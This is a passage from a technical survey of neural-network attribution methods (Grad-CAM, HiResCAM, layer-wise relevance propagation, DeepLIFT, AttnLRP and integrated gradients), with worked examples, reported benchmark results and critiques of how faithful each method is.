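Selvaraju and colleagues justify this step by arguing that negative locations probably belong to other classes. When they left the ReLU out, the top-1 error in locating objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But taking the absolute value of every derivative lowered the error slightly, to 58.19%, even though this counts evidence against the class as evidence for it. They attribute this result partly to ImageNet, where most images contain only one class. The result also means that a method can locate objects well without getting the signs of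 the contributions right. Reversing the sign of the gradients before step 3 shows the discarded evidence, which in the example gives [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. Selvaraju and colleagues call this kind of map a counterfactual explanation.

Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer because its units respond to object parts and still correspond to positions in the image. The fully connected layers after it lose that spatial information. In VGG-16 the layer is a 14 × 14 grid, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph. At this resolution the method misses thin objects such as bicycles. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their maps get worse at locating the object the earlier the layer is.

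Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged heatmap, pixel by pixel, with a guided backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the heatmap shows where the cat is, and the product also shows its stripes. But this fine detail comes entirely from guided backpropagation, so it depends little on the trained weights.

### The original tests

To localise objects, Selvaraju and colleagues kept every location above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. They tested this on the validation images of the 2015 ImageNet challenge, where an answer counts only if both the class and the box are right. The table gives errors as percentages.

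| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, VGG-16 | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
| CAM, modified VGG-16 | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |

Grad-CAM clearly localizes objects better than the gradient map. Its small top-1 lead over CAM arises because the network modified for CAM misclassifies more images. Among the images that each network classified correctly, CAM drew a correct box for 64% and Grad-CAM for 62%. Grad-CAM produced roughly the same maps as CAM without retraining the network or reducing its classification accuracy.

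Two studies with crowd workers tested Guided Grad-CAM, not the plain heatmap. In the first, 43 workers saw maps for photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object and had to say which one the map showed. The study used 90 pairs of image and category and collected nine answers for each map. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would be right about half the time, so Guided Grad-CAM was an improvement, but the maps still misled or confused many people.

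The second study tested whether maps help people recognise the better model. It compared AlexNet with the more accurate VGG-16 on images that both classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 means VGG-16 is clearly more reliable, 54 workers gave an average of 1.27 after seeing Guided Grad-CAM maps and 1.00 after seeing guided backpropagation maps. Most of the preference for VGG-16 was therefore present without Grad-CAM. The workers may also have just preferred the model whose maps looked tidier, which would mislead them if a poor model produced tidy maps.

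Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with how the network's output changed when they covered patches of the image. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, so Grad-CAM matched these changes better, but neither method matched them closely.

In their most practical demonstration, they trained a classifier on image search results to tell doctors from nurses. It reached only 82% accuracy on new images, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added images of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy rose to 90%.

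A single map can still be hard to interpret. In Molnar's *Saliency Maps*, VGG-16 classifies a dog sitting behind a book as a greyhound, and Grad-CAM highlights only the book. Either the network used the book, or Grad-CAM marked the wrong place.

### Can the average point to the wrong place?

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) traces the second possibility to step 3. In a network without global average pooling, the derivative can vary by position, and averaging removes this variation.

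In the example above, suppose the derivatives for A1 are [[2, 0], [0, 0]]. Their average is still 0.5, so the Grad-CAM map stays the same and is brightest at the bottom right. But A1 has a derivative of zero there and A2 has an activation of zero, so that location contributes nothing to the score. HiResCAM, a proposed replacement for Grad-CAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own derivative before adding up the feature maps. With derivatives of −0.25 throughout A2, it gives [[2, −1], [0, 0]] before the ReLU, so the top left is brightest.

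If a single fully connected layer follows the chosen layer, these products add up exactly to the class score, apart from the constant, so HiResCAM is certain to mark the grid cells that raised the score. With several fully connected layers, as in VGG-16, neither method has this guarantee. Even a correct map only identifies cells in the last feature maps, and each cell takes in a much larger part of the photograph than the square the heatmap colours.

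The objection does not apply to some of the most popular networks. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet end in global average pooling and one linear layer, and Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps for them at the last convolutional layer. To compare the methods, they had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) reports negligible differences between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on a MobileNetV2 model. This is expected if pooling directly follows the chosen layer, as it normally does in MobileNetV2, because the derivative is then the same at every position, regardless of the layers after the pooling.

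In other networks, Grad-CAM can highlight regions the model did not use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-like model that could not use the lower part of the image, yet most CAM-based methods still gave that part positive scores. Draelos and Carin show chest scans where Grad-CAM highlights the heart and body wall, as if the model had used them to find lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs.

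People may nevertheless prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps, and for most of the 20 object classes the workers judged Grad-CAM's bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the true outlines of the objects. Draelos and Carin accept that this makes Grad-CAM useful for segmentation, but they reject it as evidence of how well the maps explain the classifier. If a classifier recognises trains by their tracks, a correct explanation has to mark the tracks.

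### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no feature maps. It cuts the image into patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a token. Many versions add a class token, which the final layer uses to compute the class scores. The usual adaptation of Grad-CAM, which *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes, treats the patch tokens as a spatial grid and each coordinate of their vectors as a feature map.

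Applying Grad-CAM to a vision transformer leaves many choices open. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several places in each layer from which one can take activations, including the normalised tokens, the attention weights and the MLP output. The channel weights can come from the derivatives of either the patch tokens or the class token. One standard model has twelve layers, which allows well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM. On a photograph of a terrier, some of these marked the dog, others marked the background, and some from the final layer were nearly blank. The blank maps occur because the classifier reads only the class token, so the patch tokens at the very end don't affect the score and their derivatives are zero.

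Wall and colleagues also examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to such models. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and just 26 either justified the adaptation or cited work that had made one. A reader told only that a paper "used Grad-CAM" therefore can't reproduce its heatmap, and with 100 versions to choose from, researchers can easily publish the most convincing one.

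Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, fixed one standard configuration per model and compared 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers, with 1,000 photographs. One measure, the pointing game, checks whether the brightest pixel falls inside a box around the object. Another is the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM's results on four of the models were:

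| Model | Brightest pixel in the box | Brightness inside the outline |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B (attention within local windows) | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| *Random map* | *0.61* | *0.18* |

The first measure gives inflated scores to any map with a bright spot near the centre, because the boxes are large. On the second, Grad-CAM puts only about half of its brightness on the object, even where it scores 1.00 on the first. VarGrad, the variance of gradients over noisy copies, equals or beats it on five of the eight models. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent lead is largely an artefact of the boxes. Their conclusion is fair for the perfect scores, but Grad-CAM still has the best outline score of the six methods they tested this way on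 ViT-B/16, Swin-B and the multi-axis transformer MaxViT-S.

The failure on EfficientViT is more serious. Its attention lets every location draw on the whole image, and Nishankar and colleagues found that its final activations are much more evenly spread than Swin's, so the brightest spot often misses the object. Grad-CAM's maps also changed far more under tiny changes to the image on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50. Both localisation measures assume that the classifier used the object, an assumption Draelos and Carin warn against. On ResNet-50, for example, the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU adds up to the score, so some of the brightness outside the outline may be background that the network used.

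Newer variants also try to recover the negative values that the ReLU discards. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tests BiCAM, a bidirectional method for vision transformers, by removing an image's 196 patches one at a time in order of their scores. BiCAM scored 0.382 overall on ImageNet, against 0.369 for AGCAM, the next best method. BiCAM did better when the lowest-scoring patches were removed first, because the prediction stayed intact for longer, while AGCAM was slightly better at picking the most important patches. One would expect this pattern from a map that separates harmful patches from neutral ones.

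### Scores for feature maps

Every method in this family multiplies an internal activation by a derivative. Bau describes Grad-CAM as dividing salience among high-level features inside the network rather than among pixels, although he finds no simple theoretical justification for averaging the gradient. Without the averaging, the second version of the example has eight products, one for each position in each feature map:

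| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding up each column gives the HiResCAM heatmap, and adding up each row gives a score for each feature map. A1 raised the class score by 2 and A2 lowered it by 1. Grad-CAM's averaged weight would give A1 a score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 instead. As Draelos and Carin note, the products are gradient × input with an activation in place of the pixel. Their implicit baseline is an activation of zero. Attribution patching scores a language model's components with the same product, but its baseline is the activation from a second prompt.

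## How does layer-wise relevance propagation divide up a prediction?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a class score among the pixels of the image by passing it backward through the network one layer at a time. It splits each neuron's share among that neuron's inputs according to how much each contributed to the neuron's value. LRP continues to the pixels, so its heatmap has the resolution of the image, while Grad-CAM stops at a late layer and enlarges the result.

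Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). They call a neuron's share of the class score its relevance and require the relevances in every layer to add up to that score. This requirement, known in the LRP literature as conservation, is completeness applied to every layer.

Conservation alone doesn't determine how to split the score. Bach and colleagues show this with a linear classifier whose score is split in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as it, so no pixel can count as evidence against the prediction. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many procedures can satisfy. The procedures in use differ in how they split relevance at each neuron.

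### Five answers for one neuron

A neuron k computes z_k = Σ_j a_j · w_jk + b_k and then applies a ReLU. Here a_j is the activation of input j, w_jk its weight and b_k the bias, so input j contributes a_j · w_jk to z_k. If R_k is the relevance of neuron k, the simplest rule gives input j

R_j = Σ_k (a_j · w_jk / z_k) · R_k

where the sum runs over all the neurons that j feeds. The other rules change only the fraction. In the table, a raised + keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and a raised − does the reverse.

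| Rule | Fraction of R_k that input j receives |
|---|---|
| 0-rule | a_j w_jk / z_k |
| ε-rule | a_j w_jk / (z_k + ε), or z_k − ε if z_k is negative |
| γ-rule | a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk⁺) / Σ_l a_l (w_lk + γ w_lk⁺) |
| αβ-rule | α (a_j w_jk)⁺ / Σ_l (a_l w_lk)⁺ − β (a_j w_jk)⁻ / Σ_l (a_l w_lk)⁻, with α − β = 1 |

The sums include the bias as an extra input with an activation of 1. Bach and colleagues write the last rule in an equivalent form, with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign.

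Consider the neuron h = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) at x = (1, 2). The contributions are 3 and −2, so the output is 1. If the neuron's relevance is also 1, the rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.25 | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ε-rule divides both contributions by 1.25 instead of 1, so 0.2 of the relevance disappears. The γ-rule doubles the positive weight from 3 to 6. The contributions become 6 and −2, which sum to 4, so the shares are 6/4 and −2/4. As γ grows, the shares approach those in the last row, where the negative contribution no longer counts.

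Deleting inputs doesn't settle which row is right. Deleting x₂ raises the output from 1 to 3, which matches the −2 that the 0-rule assigns to it. Deleting x₁ lowers the output from 1 to 0, which matches the 1 in the last row. No row can match both effects, because they add up to −1 and the relevances in a row must add up to the output, which is 1.

Bach and colleagues introduced ε because the 0-rule's fractions can become very large when the contributions nearly cancel. At x = (1, 2.99) the output is 0.01 and the fractions are 300 and −299. An ε of 0.25 reduces them to about 11.5 and −11.5. The effect depends on the size of ε. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation for a software package, gives a default of 0.000001, which does little more than prevent division by zero, whereas in the worked example ε removes a fifth of the relevance.

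### Which rule goes where

Most users mix the rules. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, give advice for image classifiers that largely follows the overview Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*:

| Layer | Advised rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very top of the network | 0-rule | The function is still simple there |
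| Fully connected layers and the topmost convolutions | ε-rule | It drives neurons with weak or contradictory inputs towards zero |
| Lower convolutions | γ-rule or αβ-rule | The effect of a single pixel is hard to isolate, so positive contributions get preference |
| Pixels | A special rule that uses the lowest and highest possible pixel values | Pixel values can be negative, and the γ- and αβ-rules assume inputs that are not |

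At a max-pooling layer, LRP assigns all the relevance to the location that held the largest value. Batch normalisation, a rescaling step common in image networks, is merged into the neighbouring layer before LRP starts.

Advice on which rule to use varies. Julia-XAI describes the ε-rule as common on middle layers. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest using the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer, since it has no parameter to set. If an objective test of explanation quality exists, they also suggest searching over rules and parameters. Such a search is reasonable, but the heatmap then depends on the test's assumptions.

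### The 0-rule and gradient × input

In a ReLU network without biases, the 0-rule gives the same scores as gradient × input. To see why, divide each neuron's relevance by its activation and call the result c_k = R_k / a_k. An active ReLU has a_k = z_k, so R_k / z_k is also c_k, and the 0-rule becomes

R_j = a_j · Σ_k w_jk · c_k, which means c_j = Σ_k w_jk · c_k

with the sum running over the active neurons. Inactive neurons have no relevance to pass on. This is the chain rule for a ReLU network. At the output, the relevance equals the class score, so c starts at 1, as in backpropagation. Every c_j is therefore the derivative of the class score with respect to a_j, and the relevance is the activation times that derivative.

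If the network has biases and the denominator z_k includes them, the scores still equal gradient × input but no longer add up to the output. According to Bach and colleagues, each neuron passes on only the fraction 1 − b_k / z_k of its relevance, and its bias absorbs the rest.

The 0-rule therefore has the same problems with noise and saturation as gradient × input. Samek and colleagues accept this and reserve the rule for simple functions. On such networks, LRP differs from a gradient method only when it uses the other rules, which also require the user to make choices.

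### The deep Taylor justification

Bach and colleagues say LRP has an advantage over a Taylor expansion because it needs no second point besides the input. Deep Taylor decomposition, a later theory from the same group, shows that LRP's rules do assume a second point for each neuron.

A Taylor expansion is inaccurate for a whole network but exact for a single ReLU neuron that stays active. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore works neuron by neuron and assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant, R_k ≈ a_k · c_k. It expands this small function around a reference point ã, and input j receives

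(a_j − ã_j) · w_jk · c_k

If the neuron's output at ã is zero, these terms add up to all of R_k. Each choice of ã gives a different rule. For the neuron 3x₁ − x₂ at (1, 2), with c = 1, the reference points are:

| Rule | Reference point | Output there | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule | (0, 0) | 0 | 3, −2 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.25 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 2.4, −1.6 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0 | 1.5, −0.5 |
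| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | (0.67, 2) | 0 | 1, 0 |

For the γ-rule, both inputs move 0.5 from the reference point, which gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.5 × −1 = −0.5. The 0.2 that the ε-rule loses is the neuron's output at its reference point.

The reference points move closer to the actual input from the first row to the last. Samek and colleagues argue that this favours the ε- and γ-rules, because a distant reference point brings irrelevant factors into the explanation. The argument gives each rule a meaning and helps in designing new ones, such as the rule for pixels. But it doesn't establish which reference point is correct, and choosing the closest one would mean using the rule in the last row for every layer, including those where the advice is to use a different rule.

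The assumption that c_k is constant is also less well supported than the rest of the derivation, because in the lower layers c_k depends on the activations. Samek and colleagues argue that two nested sums dilute this dependence enough to ignore it. The approximation is plausible, but they don't bound its error.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on both the real input and an explicitly chosen reference input, and records how much each neuron changes between the two runs. Its basic rule replaces the slope of a ReLU with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the network's two outputs.

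DeepLIFT's Rescale rule fixes the saturated network from the DeepLIFT paper, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where the gradients for both inputs are zero at (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, a ratio of 1/2. x₁ and x₂ therefore score 0.5 each, and together they account for the rise of y from 0 to 1. The 0-rule would assign both inputs zero, because the ReLU outputs zero and the constant 1 receives the whole score.

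DeepLIFT also removes the jump in gradient × input where a ReLU switches on. For y = ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01, with a reference of 0, DeepLIFT's score is 0.01, the same as the output.

If a ReLU network has no biases and the reference input is all zeros, every neuron is zero in the reference run, so DeepLIFT's basic rule gives the same scores as the 0-rule. The two methods differ when the network has biases or the user chooses a more informative reference.

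### Do the later layers still matter?

A more serious objection to LRP concerns the rules that keep only positive contributions. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) argue that maps from many modified backward passes hardly depend on the network's later layers, which decide the class.

The proof uses the fact that each layer's backward step is a matrix whose columns hold the fractions of relevance that each upper neuron gives to the neurons below. Under the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, no fraction is negative and, without biases, each column adds up to 1. Multiplying many such matrices tends to make all the columns alike, so the product approaches rank one. The result is then the same pattern, scaled up or down, whatever relevance arrives from above.

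Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first neuron in the upper layer passes 0.7 and 0.3 of its relevance to the two neurons below, and the second passes 0.4 and 0.6. For one class, all the relevance starts at the first upper neuron, and for another, it all starts at the second.

| Layers passed | Result for the first class | Result for the second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
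| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

After five layers, the two explanations are practically identical, although they started with opposite evidence.

Rules that allow negative fractions can avoid this. If the fractions are 3 and −2 for one neuron and −1 and 2 for the other, each neuron's fractions still add up to 1, but the difference between the two explanations grows fourfold with every layer. The map then depends strongly on the class, but small differences also grow, which is one way to explain why the 0-rule is noisy in deep networks. The γ-rule lies between these extremes. Sixt and colleagues found that, of the methods they tested, only DeepLIFT kept its dependence on later layers.

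Samek and colleagues, who helped develop LRP, concede that the positive-only rule tends to give explanations with "somewhat too low selectivity" on typical image classifiers. Their layered recipe helps in the top layers, where the ε-rule keeps negative relevance. It helps less in a network like VGG-16, where 13 of the 16 layers are convolutions. Using a positive-only rule in most of those could still obscure the differences, so a moderate γ is safer.

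The other reply is empirical. Samek and colleagues explain the predictions of a network that answers questions about synthetic pictures of geometric shapes, such as "What colour is the object next to the cylinder?" They cite experiments in which the positive-only rule gave the best results on the image part of this network, and an earlier test on synthetic data with known ground truth supports judging the maps this way. The network receives the question only after the convolutions, so a map that didn't depend on the later layers couldn't reliably highlight the right object. But the mathematical argument is about depth, and this network has only four convolutional layers.

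### Products and gates

The rules so far handle weighted sums, but many networks also multiply two activations. Samek and colleagues discuss how to divide the relevance of such a product in the LSTM, an older type of network for text, in which a "gate" between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal to control how much of it gets through. Researchers have proposed giving all the relevance to the signal, giving half to each factor, or dividing it in proportion to the factors' values. Giving it all to the signal treats the gate as if it were a weight, and this clearly did best in experiments with standard LSTMs.

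In the question-answering network, the choice of backward pass changed which words scored highest. Samek and colleagues took the three highest-scoring words for every question in the validation set and counted them by type of question. For questions about whether two objects have the same shape, LRP picked "shape" most often, 5,534 times, while gradient × input most often picked "object", "the" and "thing". Occlusion, which removes a word and directly measures the change in the output, also picked "shape" most often. That agreement is better evidence about the network than a person's expectation that "shape" should matter.

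### Why transformers break conservation

Transformers contain several operations besides weighted sums and ReLUs. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) lists the remedies now in use, and small examples show what each one fixes.

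| Operation | Example | Output | Gradient × input, total | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Scores 1 and 0, values 4 and 0 | 2.92 | 3.71 | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Normalisation | First output for inputs 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | Hold the denominator constant |
| GELU activation | Input 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 | Hold the activation's gate constant |
| Multiplicative gate | 3 × 2 | 6 | 12 | Give each factor half |

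An attention head applies a softmax to its scores to get weights, then takes the weighted sum of the values. In the example the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.73 × 4 = 2.92. The gradient also flows through the scores, since a higher score would give the first value more weight. This adds 0.79 to the attributions, so they sum to more than the output. If the weights are held constant, the head is just a weighted sum and the ordinary rules apply.

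Normalisation has the opposite problem, because it loses relevance. It divides each vector by a measure of its own size, so doubling every input leaves the output unchanged. The gradient × input scores in the example are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) cites Ali and colleagues' finding that the constant term of the expansion absorbs a fraction Var/(Var + ε) of the relevance, where Var is the variance of the vector and ε is a tiny stabiliser. The paper puts this fraction at 99% for typical values, but the values it gives (a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001) make it 99.9999%, so almost no relevance would reach the layers below. With the denominator held constant, the scores in the example are 1 and 0.

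The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, computes x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) ranges from 0 to 1 and acts as a gate. Holding Φ(x) constant passes the neuron's relevance to its input unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early LRP implementations for transformers left out this step and used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks. Many language models also multiply two branches within each MLP layer, and gradient × input counts that product twice.

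These treatments leave the values computed in the forward pass unchanged. The software marks some of those values as constants, runs an ordinary backward pass, and multiplies the resulting gradient by the input to get the relevance. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this method for forecasting models and averages the absolute relevance of each input over many examples. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of operations that the automatic-differentiation library records, so users need not write rules for each architecture. The modified gradient can also replace the ordinary one when scoring a model's components, a method Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call relevance patching.

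### AttnLRP and its numbers

Holding the attention weights constant has a cost. The explanation covers the information that a head moved, but the queries and keys that made the head look at that position receive no relevance. Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to include them. At the product of attention weights and values, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each, and then passes the weights' half back through the softmax with

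R_i = x_i · (R_i′ − s_i · Σ_j R_j′)

where x_i is an attention score, s_i the softmax output at that position and R′ the relevance arriving from above. This step doesn't conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a softmax over N positions outputs 1/N even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the output doesn't come from the inputs.

They tested the method by replacing tokens or image patches with a baseline value, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse. If the attribution is good, the model's confidence falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The score is the area between the two confidence curves, and random attributions score about zero.

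| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention maps combined with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| LRP with constant attention weights (ε-rule) | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On the language model, gradient × input does barely better than chance, as one would expect if normalisation layers and products distort its scores, and AttnLRP does substantially better than the older LRP variant. On the vision transformer, the choice of rule for ordinary linear layers mattered far more than the treatment of the softmax. When Achtibat and colleagues also gave the older variant the γ-rule in its linear layers, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, almost level with AttnLRP. The γ-rule suppresses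 noise that they saw in vision transformers but not in language models.

A second test used questions whose answers appear in a given text, and checked whether the most relevant token was part of the answer. On Mixtral 8x7b, a model that routes each token to a few of several expert networks, AttnLRP was right 96% of the time and the older variant 50%. On Flan-T5-XL the gap was smaller, at 94% to 91%. On Mixtral, AttnLRP's positive scores overlapped less with the answer (0.72) than those of AtMan (0.83), a method that suppresses tokens inside the attention layers and measures the effect. The models are from 2023 or earlier. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation test has a weakness, because replacing tokens creates inputs unlike anything the model saw in training.

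LRP assigns relevance to every neuron between the output and the input, so it can also help researchers choose where to intervene. The small language model Phi-1.5 completes the prompt "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP on this prompt to find a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. After they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets that they had found with another prompt, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. Because they changed both neurons at once, the result doesn't show how much the cold neuron contributed alone.

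Later work has questioned the rules themselves. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that transformer LRP does not assign relevance to a token's position, as distinct from the token itself. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where LRP disagrees with deleting one input at a time. Splitting products evenly can contribute to such disagreements. For a product a · b · c, AttnLRP's general rule gives each factor a third of the relevance. If the code multiplies a by b first and then by c, two even splits give c half and a and b a quarter each. The relevance scores therefore depend on how the code groups the multiplications, even though the model's output is the same.

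## What does integrated gradients guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Integrated gradients (IG) compares an input with an explicitly chosen baseline, as DeepLIFT does, but it works only with true derivatives of the network's output. An input's score is its change from the baseline times the average gradient along the straight line between the two, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). With input x, baseline x′ and network output F, the score of input i is

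IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. If the baseline is a black image, the points on the line are dimmed copies of the photograph, and IG averages the gradients at all of them.

The averaging deals with saturation. In the network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), both gradients are zero at (1, 1). At a point (α, α) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the ReLU's input is 1 − 2α. This is positive on the first half of the line, where both gradients are 1, and negative on the second half, where both are 0. The average gradient is 0.5 and each input changes by 1, so each input scores 0.5. The scores sum to 1, which equals the increase in y from 0 to 1.

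IG also gives the correct total in two cases where gradient × input does not. For f(x) = x² at x = 3 with a baseline of 0, gradient × input gives 18, while IG gives 9, the true difference in output. For f = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), the derivative with respect to x₁ is 3α along the line, which averages 1.5. Multiplying by x₁ = 2 gives x₁ a score of 3. The same calculation gives x₂ a score of 3, for a correct total of 6.

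### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a point on the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the IG scores, so that sum equals F(x) − F(x′).

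The proof needs the gradient to exist at almost every point on the line. ReLU networks normally meet this condition, but a line can run along a kink. For example, the two inputs to min(x₁, x₂) are equal everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the gradient doesn't exist at any point on it and the scores depend on how the software breaks the tie.

Because the scores add up, one can read them as shares of the prediction score. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%. In a related network, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led them to discover a flaw in how the architecture combined the features of atoms and atom pairs: it did not combine them fully.

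In a ReLU network without biases, though, IG with a baseline of zero equals gradient × input. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive α multiplies its output by α, so the gradient is the same at every point on the line between the baseline and the input. Any difference between the two methods in a ReLU network with that baseline comes from the biases.

### Computing the integral

In practice a sum replaces the integral:

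1. Choose a baseline x′ and a number of steps m.
2. For each k from 1 to m, build the point x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), run the network forward and take the gradient of the output.
3. Average the m gradients, and multiply the average for each input by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
4. Add up the scores and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If they differ too much, repeat with a larger m.

Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. On the saturated two-input network, where the total should be 1, the sum converges as follows:

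| Steps | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the two scores | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

A single step uses only the gradient at the input, so the method reduces to gradient × input and fails in the same way. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step instead of the end would give exactly 1 here for any even number of steps.

The multiplication in step 3 is easy to leave out. Sankaran's course notes, *Saliency Maps*, omit it from the formula and include an exercise on whether IG and the vanilla gradient agree for a linear model. They agree under that formula because both return the weights w, but with the multiplication IG returns w(x − x′), which measures contribution instead of sensitivity.

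The check in step 4 tests only the arithmetic. Completeness holds for every baseline, so a senseless baseline also passes. The check can also miss errors in individual pixels, because they can cancel in the total.

Even when the sum that approximates integrated gradients has converged, most of it can come from unusual inputs. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) plotted the output of an ImageNet classifier along the line from a black image to a photograph. The output rose quickly at small α and then stayed flat, so most of the attribution accumulated while the image was still nearly black. The resulting heatmap mainly describes how the classifier responds to very dark images, of which it probably saw few in training.

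### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could find no empirical test that separated a misbehaving attribution method from a misbehaving network, or from the side effects of altering the image. Their requirements are:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature has a non-zero score |
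| Dummy | A feature that the function does not depend on scores zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input give the same scores |
| Linearity | The scores for a·f + b·g are a times the scores for f plus b times the scores for g |
| Completeness | The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) |
| Symmetry | Two features that are interchangeable in the function, and equal in both input and baseline, score the same |

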